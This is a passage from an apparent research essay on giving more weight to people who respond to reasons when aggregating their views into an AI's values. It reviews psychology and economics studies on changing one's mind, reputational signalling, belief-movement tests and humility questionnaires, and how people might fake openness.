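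These studies can't show how much influence a person would give up to avoid such disapproval. They compare following with blocking, so the gap may include praise for refusing to listen as well as blame for listening. Stafford's main reservation is that every experiment relied on survey ratings, which may not match how people treat a real acquaintance. Hussein and Wheeler also compared the receptiveness of real posts in partisan Reddit groups with the votes they received, but a stranger's downvote is a mild punishment.

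By contrast, Heltzel and Laurin (2021) found in *Seek and Ye Shall Be Fine* that people generally liked political allies who tried to hear and understand opponents. The effect, based on combined data from 4,231 participants, was 0.83 standard deviations, which is large for this kind of research. Participants saw these allies as tolerant, cooperative and rational. They liked allies less the more those allies seemed to validate the opponents' views or seemed as if they might adopt them.

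The two sets of results may differ because Hussein and Wheeler gave participants a vivid and typical opponent to dislike. But both are compatible with allies tolerating listening more readily than yielding. This is bad for the evaluator, because participants who listen politely but don't intend to change have the least to fear from their allies.

Even changing one's position seems to bring less social rejection than people expect. Spelman, Elnakouri and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimating the Social Costs of Political Belief Change*, asked 500 American partisans about switching sides on abortion, immigration or guns. Some predicted how a fellow party member would treat them if they switched, and the others said how they would treat a party member who did. On a rejection scale from 1 to 7, the average prediction was 3.95 and the average reaction was 2.59.

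In a second study, pairs from the same party chatted online for five minutes. The researchers then told one of them that a non-partisan video had lowered the other's agreement with the party's position by one point out of seven. Of the people in the dissenter's role, 18.7% expected their partner to ask for somebody else for the next task, which offered a bonus, but only 7.9% of partners did. The partners also divided ten cents almost evenly, keeping 5.18 cents on average. These were small, made-up changes of mind among strangers, with very little money at stake. Spelman says in Kellogg Insight's *Bucking the Party Line May Not Be as Perilous as People Think* (2026) that the downsides of dissent are real but aren't what people think they are.

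The goodwill people expect to lose matters more for the test than what they would actually lose, because they have to decide before they see how their friends react. Suppose that by conceding a point, a sincere participant would lose goodwill worth 7 to her and gain weight worth 10. If she expects to lose 12, she will keep quiet. Spelman and colleagues also surveyed 131 people who had moved away from their party's view in the past year, and those who expected harsher treatment were somewhat more likely to hide the change. An organised group that had coached many people through the process would know how much goodwill people actually lose.

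Its members can also tell their friends in private that the concession was a tactic, which a sincere participant can't honestly say. Disapproval therefore probably hurts pretenders less than it hurts sincere people. If so, making openness harder to show can't separate the two groups unless pretenders also want influence less. But an activist whose supporters don't know about the plan might have a lot to lose. It's hard to predict from these experiments how supporters would react, because nobody in them stood to gain influence by looking open.

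Sincere members of strict communities have the most to lose by showing openness. Someone in a close religious group could lose their friends, job or marriage by admitting a doubt that a person without such ties could admit safely. Suppose that 15 of the 60 sincere participants stay silent for this reason, the other 45 make the display, and it deters every pretender. Sincere participants then have 79% of the influence, so the test appears to work almost perfectly. But the silent participants' share has fallen from 15% to 8%, and each of them now has no more influence than a pretender. If they share values that are rare elsewhere, the AI will give those values less weight, even though these participants respond to reasons as well as anyone.

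It is unclear how much the strength of a community's views adds to the social penalty for showing openness. In a study in the supplement to *Overestimating the Social Costs of Political Belief Change*, some participants predicted how a fellow party member would treat them after learning that writing a case for the other side had made them less sure of the party's position on abortion. Others judged a party member who had supposedly changed in this way. The person judging agreed with the party almost completely in some cases and was more moderate in others. This difference in views accounted for only about 4% of the variation in expected and actual punishment scores, while whether participants were predicting or judging accounted for 25%. However, the reactions of online strangers, even those with firm opinions, are weak evidence of how a congregation or family would react.

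Private interviews would protect people in strict communities from disapproval for showing openness. The evaluator could no longer treat willingness to face disapproval as a sign of sincerity, but that is a small loss if the test mostly penalizes sincere people. Privacy would also help pretenders, who could feign openness without the risk that their concessions persuade their own allies.

### Giving up something one values

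A better test might be to have participants give up a position they care about. Someone persuaded by a good argument wants the old position less, or not at all, so they lose little by giving it up, while a pretender still wants it. The loss is real only if the evaluator replaces the old position with the new one in the weighted average.

Even so, a pretender can come out ahead. Let the two people at 90 be pretenders who announce that good arguments have moved them to 70, and give each of them a weight of 3. The average rises from 50 to 740/14, or about 53, so conceding has brought the result closer to what they want. If they announce a position *x* and receive a weight of *w* each, they gain whenever

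$$\frac{8 \times 40 + 2wx}{8 + 2w} > 50, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad x > 50 + \frac{40}{w}$$

With a weight of 3, a participant feigning openness benefits from announcing any position above 63.3. They would have to concede almost 27 points before it hurt them, or 36 points with a weight of 10. A bigger reward for openness therefore means the test must require a bigger concession, but few arguments justify moving so far at once. A sincere participant who moved by 5 points because the argument deserved no more would fail the test.

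Conceding a point is also easy for people who never cared about it. Someone who is indifferent to animal welfare but passionate about free speech can give way on animals and use the influence this earns to promote free speech. A person who has campaigned for animals for twenty years may find it painful to concede even to an argument they accept. If the evaluator treats concessions as a sign of responsiveness, the indifferent person will seem more responsive than the campaigner.

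Pretenders can also prepare such concessions in advance. A participant who cares about only two of ten questions might declare firm views on all ten, then give up the other eight one by one, each after hearing a respectable argument. They would appear to have changed their mind eight times. A sincere participant who had declared only real convictions might change one of them, giving up something they cared about, and look stubborn by comparison.

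A fixed budget makes these decoys less attractive, but perhaps not by enough to deter pretenders. Suppose participants divide 100 points of importance among the questions at the start, and their influence on each question is their points multiplied by their weight. A pretender who puts 30 points on a decoy has 70 left for the question they care about. If conceding the decoy triples their weight from 1 to 3, their influence on that question is 210, compared with 100 if they had put all their points on it. The decoy increases their influence on that question as long as it takes less than two-thirds of their points.

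It would be more effective to count the extra weight only on the question where the participant conceded. The pretender would then gain influence only over something they don't care about. They could still try to split one question into a part they care about and several parts they don't, so the evaluator should decide what counts as a question.

Old records could also help. Spence distinguishes signals, which people can alter, from "indices", which they can't, and a person's past is an index because it has already happened. If a participant claims to have abandoned a lifelong belief, the evaluator can look for signs that they held it before the scheme became public. This would expose people who invented a belief so they could claim to abandon it. But many people have left no public record of their beliefs, and over time fewer participants would have records that predate the scheme.

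### Binding oneself in advance

A participant could also agree beforehand to accept a study's result. For example, two people might disagree about whether an AI should discuss drug doses with users, mainly because they disagree about whether this leads to more overdoses. Before a study begins, each agrees to take the other's position if the results go against them. The evaluator then uses the loser's agreed position in the average, whatever the loser says afterwards.

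Someone who would change their mind on seeing the results gives up little by promising to do so. The main danger for them is a misleading study, which would tie them to a position that the rest of the evidence doesn't support. A pretender loses whenever the study goes against them, misleading or not. Suppose the study has a 50% chance of going against a participant, and a 10% chance of both going against them and being misleading. If being stuck with an unwanted position is a loss of *L*, a pretender who makes the promise loses 0.5*L* on average and a sincere participant loses 0.1*L*. Because the pretender's average loss is five times as large, the promise can deter pretenders even if they value the weight at 40 and sincere participants value it at only 10. Any *L* above 80 and up to 100 would deter the pretenders without deterring the sincere.

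Losing the question also hurts people more if they care more about it, whereas ten hours of reading takes the same time from everyone. If the pretender cares four times as much about drug doses as the sincere participant does, *L* is four times as large for the pretender and the ratio rises from 5 to 20. The pretenders who care most are then no longer the hardest to deter, as long as the promise concerns what they want to influence.

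The odds are hypothetical, and a pretender would try to change them by picking a study almost certain to support their position. With a 5% chance of losing, their expected loss from the promise would be 0.05*L*, half that of a sincere participant who accepted the even bet. An opponent or the evaluator should therefore choose the study.

Finding a question with the right stakes could also be difficult. Spence shows that sorting can fail when education is available only in large increments. If applicants could get either 1 unit or 3, requiring 1 would not keep the less productive away, and getting 3 would not be worthwhile for anyone. In the example above, a question with an *L* of 50 would let the pretenders through, and one with an *L* of 200 would drive the sincere participants away.

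A more basic limitation is that no study can settle many disagreements about values, such as how much freedom is worth compared with safety. Even where facts matter, a participant who turns out to be wrong about overdoses may have another, possibly good, reason for the same position. Participants could instead promise to accept a panel's verdict, which would cover more questions, but someone who changes their views only for good reasons may want to hear the panel's reasons first.

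## Changing one's mind to build a reputation

An evaluator who followed participants for several months would see which of them changed their views, by how much, how often and after which arguments. Employees leave similar records at work, and economists have modelled how they change their views, or refuse to, to impress an employer.

### Fast learners who stop learning

*Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (Prendergast and Stole, 1996) studies a manager who keeps adjusting an investment as information about it arrives. The manager wants to look like a fast learner, so at first they exaggerate what they have learned. Later they become unwilling to change the investment, even when new information justifies it.

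A small calculation suggests why the same wish leads to both mistakes. Suppose that the project's true value varies around everyone's starting estimate with a variance of 1. Each new piece of information has an error with a variance of 1 for an able manager and 4 for a less able one. If both managers update honestly, the average squared change in their estimates is:

| Piece of information | Able manager | Less able manager |
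|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Second | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Third | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Fourth | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The able manager revises their estimate more at first because their information is better, and less later because the estimate is already close to the truth. A manager who wants to look able therefore has an incentive to overreact early and underreact from the third piece of information onwards. Li (2007) explains in *Changing One's Mind when the Facts Change* that the early exaggeration is safe because the manager's reputation does not depend on the starting estimate. After that, each change amounts to admitting that the last choice was wrong.

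A participant who wanted to seem quick to grasp arguments might likewise change position sharply in the first session and then defend the new position against every later argument. The change would impress an evaluator who watched only that session.

### When a change of mind looks clever

In Li's own model, changing one's mind can improve a reputation. A consultant advises the owner of a company on an investment that is equally likely to be good or bad. The consultant gets a first clue and reports it, then gets a better clue and reports again. The owner decides whether to invest, and everyone later learns whether the investment was good. The consultant's next fee depends on how likely the owner then thinks it is that the consultant is smart rather than mediocre.

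Suppose half of consultants are smart and the rest are mediocre. A smart consultant's first clue is right 80% of the time and the second 95%, while a mediocre consultant's clues are right 50% and 60% of the time. If everyone reports honestly, being right twice is best for a consultant's reputation, followed by changing to the right answer, changing to the wrong one, and being wrong twice.

When the two clues conflict, a smart consultant should be 83% sure that the second is right, and a mediocre one 60% sure. Repeating the first report produces either the best record or the worst. It would produce the best only 17% of the time for the smart consultant and 40% of the time for the mediocre one, so the mediocre one is more tempted to hide the conflict. But changes of mind can't identify smart consultants perfectly, because if only smart consultants changed their reports, mediocre ones would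 start changing theirs to look smart.

How a changed report looks to the owner depends on how much the investment could earn or lose. If a bad investment loses as much as a good one earns, the fee rises steadily with the consultant's perceived ability. With the numbers above, mediocre consultants then hide about 5% of their conflicts. Before the outcome is known, the owner thinks there is a 33% chance that a consultant who changed their report is smart, compared with 59% for one who didn't.

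Now suppose that a bad investment loses about five times what a good one earns. The owner then pays only consultants who are more likely than not to be smart, so a decent reputation is worth little and the gamble becomes more attractive. Mediocre consultants hide about 57% of their conflicts, and a change of mind becomes the better sign, though only by 52% to 49%.

Li's result also requires smart consultants' information to improve faster than mediocre consultants' information. If the mediocre consultants' information improves faster, both kinds may repeat their first report, which makes the second one useless. If consultants don't know how able they are, consistency always looks better.

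The model only partly applies to participants shaping an AI's values. A smart consultant is willing to change their mind because the outcome will probably prove them right, but no outcome can prove a participant right about how much freedom is worth. The owner also pays for accuracy, whereas an evaluator who gave people weight for updating would give them a reason to report a change even when their two clues agreed.

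The timing of the reports also matters. Li finds that if the owner waits and collects both reports at the end, consultants whose clues conflicted report the second clue twice, at least when smart consultants improve faster. Participants who earned weight by changing their minds would do the opposite, misreporting their earlier view so that it disagreed with their present one. The evaluator should therefore record everyone's starting position before they hear any arguments, although someone who already knows the rule could still lie about theirs.

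### Saying what the evaluator expects

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, ask whether an expert who wants to seem well informed will report honestly. The expert sees a clue about some fact and sends a message, with no direct penalty for lying. An evaluator later learns the fact and revises their opinion of the expert. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that full honesty is impossible here except in specially balanced cases.

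Suppose everyone starts 80% sure that the answer to some question is yes, and experts' clues are right 70% of the time on average. An expert who doesn't know their own ability and gets a clue pointing to no should still think yes is 63% likely. Saying yes gives them the better chance of looking right, so they say yes whatever the clue was. Experts will report their clues honestly only if the starting probability of yes is between 30% and 70%.

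In many of the other cases Ottaviani and Sørensen examine, experts also shift their reports towards what the evaluator expects, because an extreme report looks like it came from bad information. Experts who know how good they are may exaggerate instead. The reports usually convey some information, but it is coarser than what the experts know. The same problem arises when the reward is influence. Ottaviani and Sørensen credit Bayarri and DeGroot with being the first, in the late 1980s, to analyse experts whose opinions gain weight when they gave a high probability to what then happened. Those experts did best by reporting probabilities they didn't believe.

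A participant who wants to look responsive would concede to arguments the evaluator probably finds strong and resist those the evaluator probably finds weak. The evaluator may not find this suspicious. In *How People Think Others Update Beliefs*, Agranov and Detkova (2026) had people predict how someone with a different opinion would react to new evidence about factual claims, some of them political. On average, people expected the other person to move towards their own view. That is reasonable for anyone who thinks they are right, since they expect the evidence to support their view. But it means that an evaluator who favours safety over freedom will find it natural when a pretender moves towards safety. People also expected about as much movement from unreliable evidence as from reliable evidence, so an evaluator might not notice someone who yields as readily to weak arguments as to strong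 ones.

Some people may prefer to say nothing. Smirnov and Starkov (2026) model an analyst who chooses when to make a prediction. Any prediction hurts the analyst's reputation in the short run, while silence slowly improves it. An evaluator could require every participant to state a position, but some would then make one up.

### False starting points

The easiest way to exploit a rule that rewards participants for updating their views is to lie about one's initial opinion. A participant who is 50% sure of a claim says that they are 90% sure, listens to an argument against it, and then pretends to have been persuaded down to 50%. The evaluator records a 40-point drop, and the participant's final recorded opinion is the one they held all along.

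Pretenders can also avoid the sacrifice that some concessions require by lying about where they started. The two pretenders in the earlier example who wanted a rating of 90 could claim to start at 40, like the majority, and pretend that the first decent argument for freedom persuaded them to move to 90. They would earn extra weight without giving anything up. Unlike a decoy, this trick works on the question the pretender cares about most.

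A rule that rewards every update also encourages people to make too many, and the most fickle participants gain the most from it. In *A Puzzle About Fickleness*, Woodard asks why changing one's mind once can be admirable when doing it constantly seems irrational. Part of the answer is that people who keep reconsidering get evidence that they will never settle.

### A test of belief movement

Probability theory can help detect some of these feigned changes of mind. Averaged over everything they might hear, a rational person should expect no change in their confidence in a claim. If Ann is 90% sure of a claim but expects to be 50% sure after tomorrow's debate, she should already be less sure today.

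Suppose that Ann really is 90% sure, and that the debate will either lower this to 50% or raise it to 100%. Weighted by their likelihood, the two results have to average 90%, so she has a one in five chance of falling to 50%. No other debate could give her a higher chance of ending at 50% or below. If she starts out 90% sure on each of three unrelated questions, the chance that she ends at 50% or below on all three is at most 0.8%.

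Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, developed a test that works even if the tester doesn't know what evidence the person saw. Let π<sub>t</sub> be the person's stated probability at time *t*. Movement is the squared change in this probability. Uncertainty is π<sub>t</sub>(1 − π<sub>t</sub>), which is highest at 50% and zero when the person is certain. For a single step, movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is

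$$(\pi_{t+1}-\pi_t)^2-\big[\pi_t(1-\pi_t)-\pi_{t+1}(1-\pi_{t+1})\big]=(2\pi_t-1)(\pi_t-\pi_{t+1})$$

The first factor on the right is fixed before the new evidence arrives, and the second averages zero for a rational person. Expected movement therefore equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, so someone whose opinions swing a lot should, on average, end up much more certain.

Ann's fall to 50% gives an excess movement of 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, and a rise to 100% gives −0.08, so one fall and four rises cancel out. A pretender who stages the fall on every question has no rises to offset the falls and scores 6.4 over 20 questions, while an honest person in Ann's position would usually score between about −1.4 and 1.4. The test also detects needless reversals. Someone who goes from 90% to 60% and back, twice, has an excess of 0.36 and is no more certain than before.

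An evaluator would need a lot of data to use this test. Augenblick and Rabin suggest, based on simulations, applying it only when the squared changes add up to at least 3. Each staged fall contributes 0.16, so reaching 3 takes 19 of them. The questions should also be independent, because one honest change in a person's outlook could shift ten related opinions at once.

Some pretenders would pass anyway. At a starting point of 50%, the right-hand side of the equation is always zero, so a pretender could claim to be undecided every time and then claim to have been persuaded to 90%. Someone who ignores every argument also scores zero, so the test can detect too much movement but can't confirm that a person is responsive. A pretender who knows the test could even stage one fall and four rises for every five questions, though the test would still limit how much openness they could display.

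But sincere people might fail the test. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events and had no reward for changing their forecasts. On average, their forecasts moved 20% more than their reduction in uncertainty justified. Those whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do the same in the second half. The correlation was 0.23 overall and 0.71 among people who made more forecasts than average, so a strict threshold would repeatedly penalise the same sincere people. In a simulation, the forecasts of simulated people who slightly discounted what they already knew moved 14% too much, and the forecasts of those who discounted it somewhat more moved 66% too much. The evaluator would do better to compare participants with ordinary sincere people than with an ideal reasoner, but would first have to find people known to be sincere.

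The test also needs probabilities, and a rating of 90 for freedom over safety isn't one. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of estimates, however erratic, could come from a rational person if nobody knows the scale of what they are estimating. Participants could state how likely they think it is that freedom should come first, but people don't agree on what would make such a probability correct. Some sincere changes in values, such as those that follow the birth of a child, may also leave a person no more certain than before. The test is better suited to factual beliefs that bear on values, such as whether discussing drug doses leads to more overdoses.

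### Copying a sincere record

Once pretenders learned what the test measured, they could adjust their behaviour to pass it. The same might be true of any test. Suppose sincere people leave various records of concessions and refusals, some more often than others. If pretenders can work out these frequencies, they can produce the same records equally often. Even with better statistics, the records would then be no more useful for identifying sincere people than declarations of openness, which anyone can make.

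This mimicry argument assumes that pretenders can easily predict what a sincere person would do. They can predict this if the evaluator publishes the arguments in advance, or if everyone knows which ones are good. The evaluator could instead use 20 unfamiliar arguments, some plausible but bad. If sincere people responded correctly to 80% of them and pretenders guessed correctly 60% of the time, a pass mark of 15 correct responses would let through 80% of the sincere people and 13% of the pretenders. But a clever pretender may judge arguments as well as anyone and not act on them, in which case both groups would pass equally often.

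The argument also assumes that pretenders can copy sincere people without giving up much. A real concession means giving up a position they want to promote, so they would rather copy the sincere people who heard the arguments and had good reason to stay at 90. One pretender could do this without attracting attention, but a large group couldn't. If one in five sincere people who start at 90 gives way, one in five pretenders who start there has to give way too, or the group will look unusually stubborn on that question. An evaluator who compares whole groups might notice pretenders whose individual records look fine, although a few sincere people with similar views could be mistaken for pretenders.

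Finally, pretenders have to know when they are being assessed and what earns influence. They had no reason to fake the changes of mind they declared online before the scheme existed, and faking the right behaviour would be harder if the evaluator kept the scoring rule secret. If they can't tell when the scoring starts, they have to keep up the act all the time. Doing that is much harder than behaving well in one interview, especially when they are with friends who share their real views.

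### When another person's change of mind is evidence

Philosophers have recently asked when someone else's change of mind is a reason to reconsider one's own view. *The Epistemic Significance of Mind-Changing* (Woodard 2025) gives the example of Bella, who thinks friendship matters more than family, and Alicia, who disagrees. Bella has more reason to listen if Alicia used to share her view than if Alicia has always put family first. In that case, Alicia has probably given the question more thought, and she may have corrected a mistake or come across something Bella has missed. Bella also can't assume that Alicia doesn't understand the other side. None of this directly shows that family matters more, but it gives Bella a reason to think again.

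This works only if Alicia's change was genuine. Woodard follows the philosopher Annette Baier in holding that people can't change their mind unless they had made it up in the first place, so dropping a view one only pretended to hold doesn't count. To judge whether a change came from good reasons, Woodard suggests looking at what the person gained or lost by it. A change that brings someone money, approval or promotion is weaker evidence of good reasons than one that leaves them worse off. One of her examples is Tulsi Gabbard, who had long been suspicious of the US surveillance power Section 702 but endorsed it when she needed senators' votes for her confirmation in 2025. Shields, in *On the value of changing your mind*, likewise argues that people are very good at performing a commitment to truth, and that the best sign of a real commitment is changing one's mind in response to evidence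 when one is likely to lose by it.

If people gain influence by changing their minds, they have an extra reason to do so, and the same concession becomes weaker evidence that they respond to reasons once the scheme begins. Woodard notices a similar tension in ordinary life. If people lost less by admitting a mistake, more of them would do it, but others would learn less from each admission. Even then, sacrifice isn't a reliable sign of good reasoning, since people who join cults may give up a great deal and still reason badly.

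Some of Woodard's other checks would be more useful to an evaluator. One is whether people reached the new view independently. Several people with different backgrounds who separately come to the same conclusion are better evidence than a group that moves together, and they are less likely to have been coached. Another is whether the change lasts. An evaluator could withdraw the extra weight from anyone who returned to their old position without a good reason, but this wouldn't catch people who lied about their original view, because they are happy to keep the one they ended up with.

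Woodard also warns that converts are unusually persuasive, which makes the role attractive to people acting in bad faith. Being fooled occasionally does Bella little harm, because she loses only the time she spends reconsidering. An evaluator who is fooled gives away influence over an AI's values, so evaluators should want much better evidence than Bella does.

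## Psychological tests of open-mindedness and of people's ability to fake it

An evaluator could borrow a test from psychology. Psychologists have built several for a related trait, intellectual humility. This is roughly the recognition that one's knowledge has limits and one's beliefs may be wrong, and people can have it without being responsive to reasons. In *Development and validation of a multi-dimensional measure of intellectual humility*, Alfano, Iurino and colleagues (2017) imagine two people who disagree in January 2016 about who will be the next US president. On one philosopher's account, the person who expects Hillary Clinton to win can respond humbly just by accepting that other predictions are reasonable too, without changing her own. Someone who responded to every argument this way would count as humble but never change their mind.

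### Questionnaires

Psychologists usually test open-mindedness by asking people about themselves. Rudnev, Rodriguez de la Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring intellectual humility through situated behavior*, describe the General Intellectual Humility Scale as the most widely used benchmark in the field. It has six statements, such as "I accept that my beliefs and attitudes may be wrong", and people rate how well each one describes them. Agreement always counts as humility, so a strategic participant can get a perfect score by choosing the top answer six times.

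People with nothing to gain seem to answer with some accuracy. The scale's developers had nearly 400 people read an article in favour of flossing, which offered either scientific evidence or anecdotes from ordinary people, and rate the quality of the evidence from 3 to 27. Among people who rarely flossed, those with high humility scores rated the scientific version about 4.4 points higher than the anecdotal one. For those with low scores, the gap was 1.3 points, which could have been due to chance.

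This is close to what an evaluator wants to know, since it concerns sensitivity to the quality of reasons. But in *The Validity of the General Intellectual Humility Scale*, Westbrook (2022) points out that humility made no such difference among regular flossers. People may look harder at an argument when accepting it would require them to do something. The better article also didn't make readers intend to floss more often than the worse one did.

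Westbrook then tested the scale harder on 481 Americans recruited online. They rated dozens of claims that lack good evidence, such as the claim that childhood vaccines cause autism. People with higher humility scores rejected more of these claims as certainly false, but they did not reliably believe fewer of them or feel certain about fewer of them. Participants also saw a list of the claims they had endorsed and marked any they had carefully researched. Humility had no relation to the number of unfounded beliefs they said they had researched (a correlation of 0.01, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). A test of scientific knowledge and reasoning predicted all of these outcomes better than humility did.

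Another test measured the "bias blind spot", the belief that biases affect other people more than oneself. Participants read descriptions of seven common biases and rated how prone they and the average person were to each. Earlier research had found that people who claim to be less prone to these biases do no better at avoiding them. A humble person should therefore have a smaller blind spot, but people with higher humility scores tended to have a slightly larger one (a correlation of 0.17).

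The scale did better on global warming. Among people with similar politics, those with higher scores were more likely to accept that humans are causing it. But the gap between left and right was about as wide among high scorers as among low scorers.

Westbrook suspects that people need intellectual humility to report it accurately. An arrogant person may sincerely believe that they are open to argument, while a humble one remembers the times they weren't and gives themselves a middling score. Rudnev and colleagues call this the "humility paradox". The worry is plausible, but the evidence is mixed. Bowes, in *Expanding the Nomological Network of Intellectual Humility*, found little consistent evidence that the least humble people overrate themselves most. If the paradox is real, a questionnaire could give the wrong people extra influence even when everyone answers honestly.

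Alfano and colleagues tried to write statements that don't invite people to boast about being humble. Many of the 22 statements in their scale describe arrogant attitudes, such as the view that listening to opponents is a waste of time. The team also compared people's answers with their behaviour. In one study, 980 people marked the names they knew in a long list of famous people, places and concepts, some of which were made up. People who rated themselves as more open-minded were a little less likely to claim they knew the made-up ones, with a correlation of −0.16. Open-mindedness predicted this better than any of six broad personality traits did.

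The open-mindedness ratings correlated more strongly (0.37) with a questionnaire on impression management, which measures how much people present themselves in a flattering light. Some of this correlation may reflect honest answers, because considerate people have good things to report about themselves. An evaluator who marked people down for giving flattering answers would therefore penalise some who deserved their high scores.

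The list with invented items is a clever way to expose boasters, but it wouldn't expose a participant who wanted to look humble, because they could claim to know less than they do.

Self-ratings can also be checked against friends' ratings. Alfano and colleagues emailed 1,402 people whom participants had named as knowing them. The 107 who replied had known the participant for 14 years on average. Self-ratings and friends' ratings of open-mindedness had a correlation of 0.34, compared with the usual 0.40 to 0.60 for personality traits in general. Participants also rated themselves higher than their friends did (5.78 versus 5.44 out of 7).

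A correlation of 0.34 would not help an evaluator much. Suppose the friends were exactly right, both sets of ratings follow a bell curve, and everyone with a self-rating above the median gets triple weight. The half of participants who really are more open-minded would then have about 55.5% of the influence, compared with 50% under equal weights.

That assumes nobody fakes. The participants in these studies had no influence to gain from a high score. When a personality test can help them get hired, job applicants tend to describe themselves more favourably than people with nothing at stake. Influence over an AI's values would give people a similar reason to exaggerate their open-mindedness, and the test statements make it obvious which answers look good.

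In the earlier example of 60 sincere and 40 strategic participants, suppose anyone who scores above 6 out of 7 for open-mindedness gets triple weight. If the sincere participants answer like the people in the study with friends' ratings, about 40% of them will score above 6. All of the strategic participants will, since they choose the highest-scoring answer every time. The sincere participants would then have about 47% of the influence, down from 60% under equal weights. Raising the pass mark to 6.5 would reduce their share to about 42%, because only sincere participants would lose the triple weight.

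### Recalling real disagreements

Rudnev and colleagues asked about particular events instead of general tendencies. Participants recalled three recent differences of opinion with someone they knew: one of their own choosing, one in which they turned out to be wrong and one in which they turned out to be right. They described when and where each happened, then answered questions about six things they might have done or thought, such as listening carefully. If they said yes, they were asked how much.

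The researchers used this method with 357 English-speaking and 236 Spanish-speaking people in the United States, and with 2,567 people in 136 villages in rural Honduras. In the English-speaking sample, the correlation between these reports and the six-statement scale was only 0.28. If scores on both tests follow a bell curve, about 41% of the people in the top half on one would be in the bottom half on the other. An evaluator's choice of test could therefore greatly change how an individual participant is rated.

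Concrete questions may leave less room for self-flattery. Once the researchers adjusted for a general tendency to say yes, the scores were unrelated to a measure of socially desirable answering. They could make this adjustment because the open-minded answer to two of the six questions is no, as when people were asked whether they thought their own opinion was worth more. The adjustment corrects for people who agree with everything, but not for a strategic participant who reads the questions and says yes to four and no to the other two.

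Participants could also invent the disagreement. The American samples give some idea of what people will do for a small reward, which was $10 for recalling all three events and $3 for recalling one. The researchers discarded 280 of the 637 responses in the English-speaking sample because the written answers were meaningless, such as "Good study" in place of a description of a person. Many of these probably came from bots. A believable invented story about an argument with a sister would have got through, and an evaluator could check it only by asking the sister.

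The same person's humility varied a lot from one disagreement to another, which is the most awkward result for reasons-weighted aggregation. These differences within a person accounted for 74% of the variation in the English-speaking sample and 81% in the Spanish-speaking one. Lasting differences between people accounted for the rest. People in Honduras were more consistent, but 56% of the variation there was still within persons.

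A rule that gives each person one weight assumes that responsiveness is mostly a lasting trait. If it varies as much as humility does here, the evaluator needs to observe each person many times. Let ρ be the share of the variation that lies between people, and suppose that the evaluator averages someone's humility over *k* comparable disagreements. The share of the variation in these averages that reflects lasting differences is

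$$\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

With ρ at 0.26, three disagreements give 51%. Reaching 80% would take 12 disagreements per person in the English-speaking sample, 18 in the Spanish-speaking one and 6 in Honduras. The actual numbers would be higher because these figures assume that the evaluator measures humility perfectly each time.

Some of this variation is appropriate. In all three samples, people reported more humility when they had turned out to be wrong than when they had turned out to be right, and a responsive person should give more ground when wrong. If the evaluator averaged the scores, people who were usually right would look less open than people who were usually wrong, even if both had responded perfectly to the arguments.

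Scores also vary for reasons that have nothing to do with arguments. In Honduras, people reported more humility when they disagreed with someone of higher standing, such as a parent or boss. Women there scored lower than men on average, and the other person's standing explained the gap. About 20% of women's disagreements were with people of lower standing, often their children, compared with 10% of men's. A rule based on these scores would give the women less influence over the AI because of whom they argue with.

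This is also a reason to doubt interviews. An evaluator who hands out influence has some power over the participants, so people may be humbler in the interview than with their friends, even if they don't mean to deceive anyone.

One response is to give each participant a separate weight for each topic. This would suit someone who is open-minded about economics and closed-minded about religion, but it would require several observations on every topic and wouldn't remove the effects of status.

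### Tasks that record a change of belief

An evaluator could watch how people respond to evidence and ignore what they say about themselves. Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025) did this in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right …*, a joint project by researchers who disagreed about how politics relates to rigid thinking. One camp held that conservatives are more rigid than liberals, another that extremists are more rigid than moderates, and a third that neither liberals nor conservatives are more rigid overall.

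According to Dolan (2025), in *Are conservatives more rigid thinkers?*, the rivals reviewed dozens of ways to measure rigidity before agreeing on one they all considered fair, which was how much people change their belief in a statement after seeing evidence for it. Participants rated their agreement with political statements, such as the claim that the US economy performs better under Democratic presidents. They then read a short piece of supporting evidence from a credible source, such as a university, and rated the statement again.

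The choice of statements matters because people may accept evidence more easily when it favours their own side. The team therefore tested statements on more than 2,000 people and selected balanced pairs. In one pair, the first statement was that social liberals score higher on intelligence tests, and the second was that fiscal conservatives do. An evaluator could copy this procedure and have groups with opposing values agree on the test before anyone takes it.

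Across two studies with 6,181 Americans, conservatives updated slightly less than liberals, and people with extreme views slightly less than moderates. According to Dolan, a one-standard-deviation increase in conservatism or extremism was associated with a change of less than 1.5 points on a 200-point scale. Bowes and colleagues put the gap between conservatives and liberals at about 0.05 standard deviations. With a gap that small, a randomly chosen liberal would update more than a randomly chosen conservative about 51% of the time.

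People's politics therefore predict almost nothing about how much they will update on a task like this, so a weighting rule based on such a task should not shift much influence from one side to the other, as long as the statements are balanced.

It is less clear whether questionnaires predict this kind of updating, though some research links them to related behaviour. PsyPost's *Greater intellectual humility is associated with less political myside bias* (2022) reports that people who scored higher on humility more often chose to read news articles that contradicted their views. They were also more likely to use academic achievement to choose between two students from different parties. But people who choose to read an article that contradicts their views may not change their minds because of it.

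A second set of results is less encouraging. PsyPost's *Intellectual humility is linked to less political and religious polarization* reports that more humble people were less hostile to their opponents, both in their own answers and in a behavioural task. Of the parts of humility, openness to revising one's viewpoint is the closest to responsiveness to reasons, but it was generally the weakest predictor of lower hostility, especially in the behavioural task. Perhaps people find it harder to judge in themselves than qualities such as respect for others, or perhaps it has less to do with hostility.

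The updating task also doesn't test how people respond to weak evidence. Participants saw only evidence from credible sources, so both gullible and responsive people could get the highest scores. Adding weak evidence, as in the flossing experiment, would help separate them. The table shows how much three imaginary people might change their beliefs.

| Person | Points moved after strong evidence | Points moved after weak evidence | Difference |
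|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| Gullible | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Stubborn | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Scoring people by the difference would favour the responsive person, but a strategic participant who could tell strong evidence from weak could still copy the first row. The task records what people type, and they can move a slider without changing their minds. The task's purpose is also fairly obvious, since the same statement appears before and after the evidence. Someone who wanted to look open could give a false first rating, as in the tricks with false starting points, or exaggerate the second. The participants in these studies had no reason to do either.

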